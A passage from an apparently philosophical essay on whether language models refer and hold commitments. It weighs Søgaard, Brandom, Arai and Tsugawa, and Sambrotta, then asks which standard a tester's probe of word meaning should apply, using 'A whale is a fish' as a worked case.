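The argument is doubtful when the match is between two languages. If English speakers reason about dogs as German speakers reason about Hunde, that shared pattern of inferences could explain the match. A match between words and images is better evidence, because an image model's representations reflect how things look. But it still connects the word to another representation of dogs rather than to the animals themselves. Søgaard calls this "weak" reference and claims only that there is evidence for at least that much.

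The other source of reference is the chain of people who used the words before the model did. Søgaard doesn't think this chain is enough by itself. If it were, a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would understand language, as long as its training text came from the right people. He suggests that internal structure is better for fixing the meaning of colour words, and chains of speakers for fixing what proper names refer to.

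Søgaard rejects the view that language models can refer only if they have learned from people's feedback, as chatbots have. He attributes this view to Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), who argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models' internal states can be about the world. Suppose a base model is already so good at conversation that training it on feedback changes nothing. The base model and the chatbot would then have exactly the same weights, yet on this view only the chatbot's words would refer. Søgaard finds this absurd. But he also accepts that external causes contribute to reference, so he should allow that identical models can sometimes refer to different things, as Block does for a person and her double on Twin Earth.

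If Søgaard is right, a probe directly tests one part of a word's meaning. To study the other part, a tester would have to find out how the model's representations relate to things outside the model and where the model got its words.

### Commitment and mere regularity

On Brandom's view, a model could have a stable pattern of inferences without being answerable for what it says, and this would be a more important gap than lacking a link to dogs. According to Brandom (2018), when someone says "Rex is a dog," other people can always question whether she is entitled to the claim, and she then has to give a reason or take it back. A probe records what a model tends to infer, but not whether it is answerable for anything.

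In a 2025 version of their paper, Arai and Tsugawa argue that post-training supplies the missing element. In one common method, people choose the better of a model's responses. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce responses that the second scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa compare negative feedback to the sanctions by which a community enforces its norms. On their view, a claim is correct for a model if the model ought to make it in light of this feedback.

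Arai and Tsugawa think this account suits language models because people control everything that connects a model to the world. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably describe apples that way too. They conclude that truth for a model should be a matter of agreement between the model and the people who talk to it.

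They admit that Brandom's theory fits language models imperfectly. The theory deals with separate claims, whereas a model computes with continuous numbers, and it is unclear whether models are rational agents in Brandom's sense. They also note that his theory gives perception a role, so a text-only model fits a more extreme version that he does not hold.

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, denies that current models have the status that Brandom's theory requires. He distinguishes following a rule from merely behaving in a way that fits it. When adults correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something, so they expect her to answer challenges and change what she says. Training on human feedback, he argues, only adjusts statistical patterns. He calls a model's statements simulations of assertions because there is no speaker who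 can take responsibility for them.

Sambrotta has identified a gap in Arai and Tsugawa's account. A rater who prefers one response to another may just like its tone, and need not think that the model has broken a commitment. The account also makes it hard to say that the raters are wrong. If they consistently preferred responses that called dogs reptiles, "Dogs are reptiles" would be correct for the model. Brandom wanted to keep what people do separate from what is correct, and replacing the model's habits with the raters' does not achieve this.

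Sambrotta does not show that a system built from statistical patterns could never have commitments. A description of a child's brain would not mention commitments either. If a child gets her status as someone with commitments partly from how other people treat her, he needs to explain why a model could not get it the same way. He answers that a model cannot respond to norms as norms and that no behaviour could prove otherwise, which makes his view hard to test.

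Mohiz Muhammad took a more practical approach, giving a model a made-up finding that conflicted with one of its own premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but did not clearly take back what it had said. After a model has called Rex a dog, a tester could similarly tell it that Rex hatched from an egg, then check whether it withdraws that claim and everything it inferred from it. Sambrotta would not accept passing this test as proof of commitment, but a model that failed would not even behave as if it were committed.

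### Shared standards and the instability of meaning

Brandom's approach offers a reply to the argument that holism makes meaning unstable. That argument assumes a word's meaning depends on the inferences each speaker accepts, which differ from person to person and constantly change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to base meaning on something more stable.

One reply is that the community's inferences fix a word's meaning. Ann and Ben can then disagree about whether dogs like cheese and still mean the same by "dog", because they belong to the same community. However, experts change their minds about something almost every day. If their inferences fix meanings and every word's meaning depends on the others, the meaning of every word in the language changes a little each day. So this reply explains how people can understand each other today, but not how they can understand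 what someone wrote last year.

The other reply is that the correct inferences fix the meaning, regardless of who accepts them. A person might change her mind about gold's atomic number, but the inferences she ought to make about gold stay the same. This goes further than the community reply because it allows a whole community to be wrong. Some instability remains, since a few correct inferences depend on facts that change, such as prices. Neither reply would help Block, who wanted roles to explain the behaviour of individuals, because a person acts on the inferences she actually makes, even when they are wrong.

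Both replies also imply that a word's meaning can stay the same while a model's answers change. Suppose a model calls dogs mammals on Monday and reptiles on Tuesday. If the community fixes the meaning of "dog", and the model is using the community's word, then the word meant the same thing on both days. The tester has still learned something useful, which is that the model's grasp of the word is unsteady.

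### Whose standard the probe applies

On a normative view, a probe measures how closely a model conforms to a standard, so the tester has to choose one. She could use the inferences that most speakers accept, those that experts accept or those that the model's raters preferred. The choice will rarely matter for "dog" and "mammal". But many people, unlike zoologists, call spiders insects, so a model that agrees with the zoologists would be wrong by the majority's standard.

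She must also decide who belongs to the community. The people who wrote a model's training text, the people who rated its responses and the people who use it may live in different countries and decades.

A tester who wants the correct inferences, and not just the accepted ones, has no separate list of them, so in practice she has to ask experts. If zoologists revise a classification, she will update her answer key, and the model's score will change even though its answers have not. She should therefore record which standard she used and its date, and keep the model's raw answers so that others can score them against a different standard.

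### Scoring "A whale is a fish"

Suppose a model says in every setting that whales are fish and not mammals, but otherwise gives ordinary answers about whales. The positions would classify this answer differently, and they would also disagree about what had happened if the model later switched to "mammal":

| Position | What the answer is | What a switch to "mammal" would be |
|---|---|---|
| Role theory, as in Piantadosi and Hill | Part of the role of "whale" in the model | A change in that role |
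| Fodor's atomism | A false belief, if the word refers to whales | A change of mind |
| Brandom's view, if models can have commitments | A mistake that others may correct | The withdrawal of a claim |
| Brandom's view, if they cannot | Output that does not meet the standard | A change in behaviour |

A role theorist would count the model's use of "whale" as fully stable. Whether the model means something different by the word from a zoologist would depend on whether the inference to "mammal" helps to fix its meaning. Fodor would say that they mean the same thing, as long as each one's word is linked to whales. A follower of Brandom who thinks that models can have commitments would agree, but on the grounds that the model and the zoologist share a standard for using the word.

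The tester could also ask whether seals and jellyfish are fish. If the model says "yes" to both, it may be using "fish" for anything that lives in the sea. The role theorist would then say that the unusual role belongs to "fish", not "whale". Fodor would ask whether the model's "fish" is linked to fish or to sea animals in general. If it is linked to sea animals in general, "A whale is a fish" would be true as the model uses it. The answer would still be wrong by the zoologists' standard, unless the model was talking to people who use "fish" that broadly.
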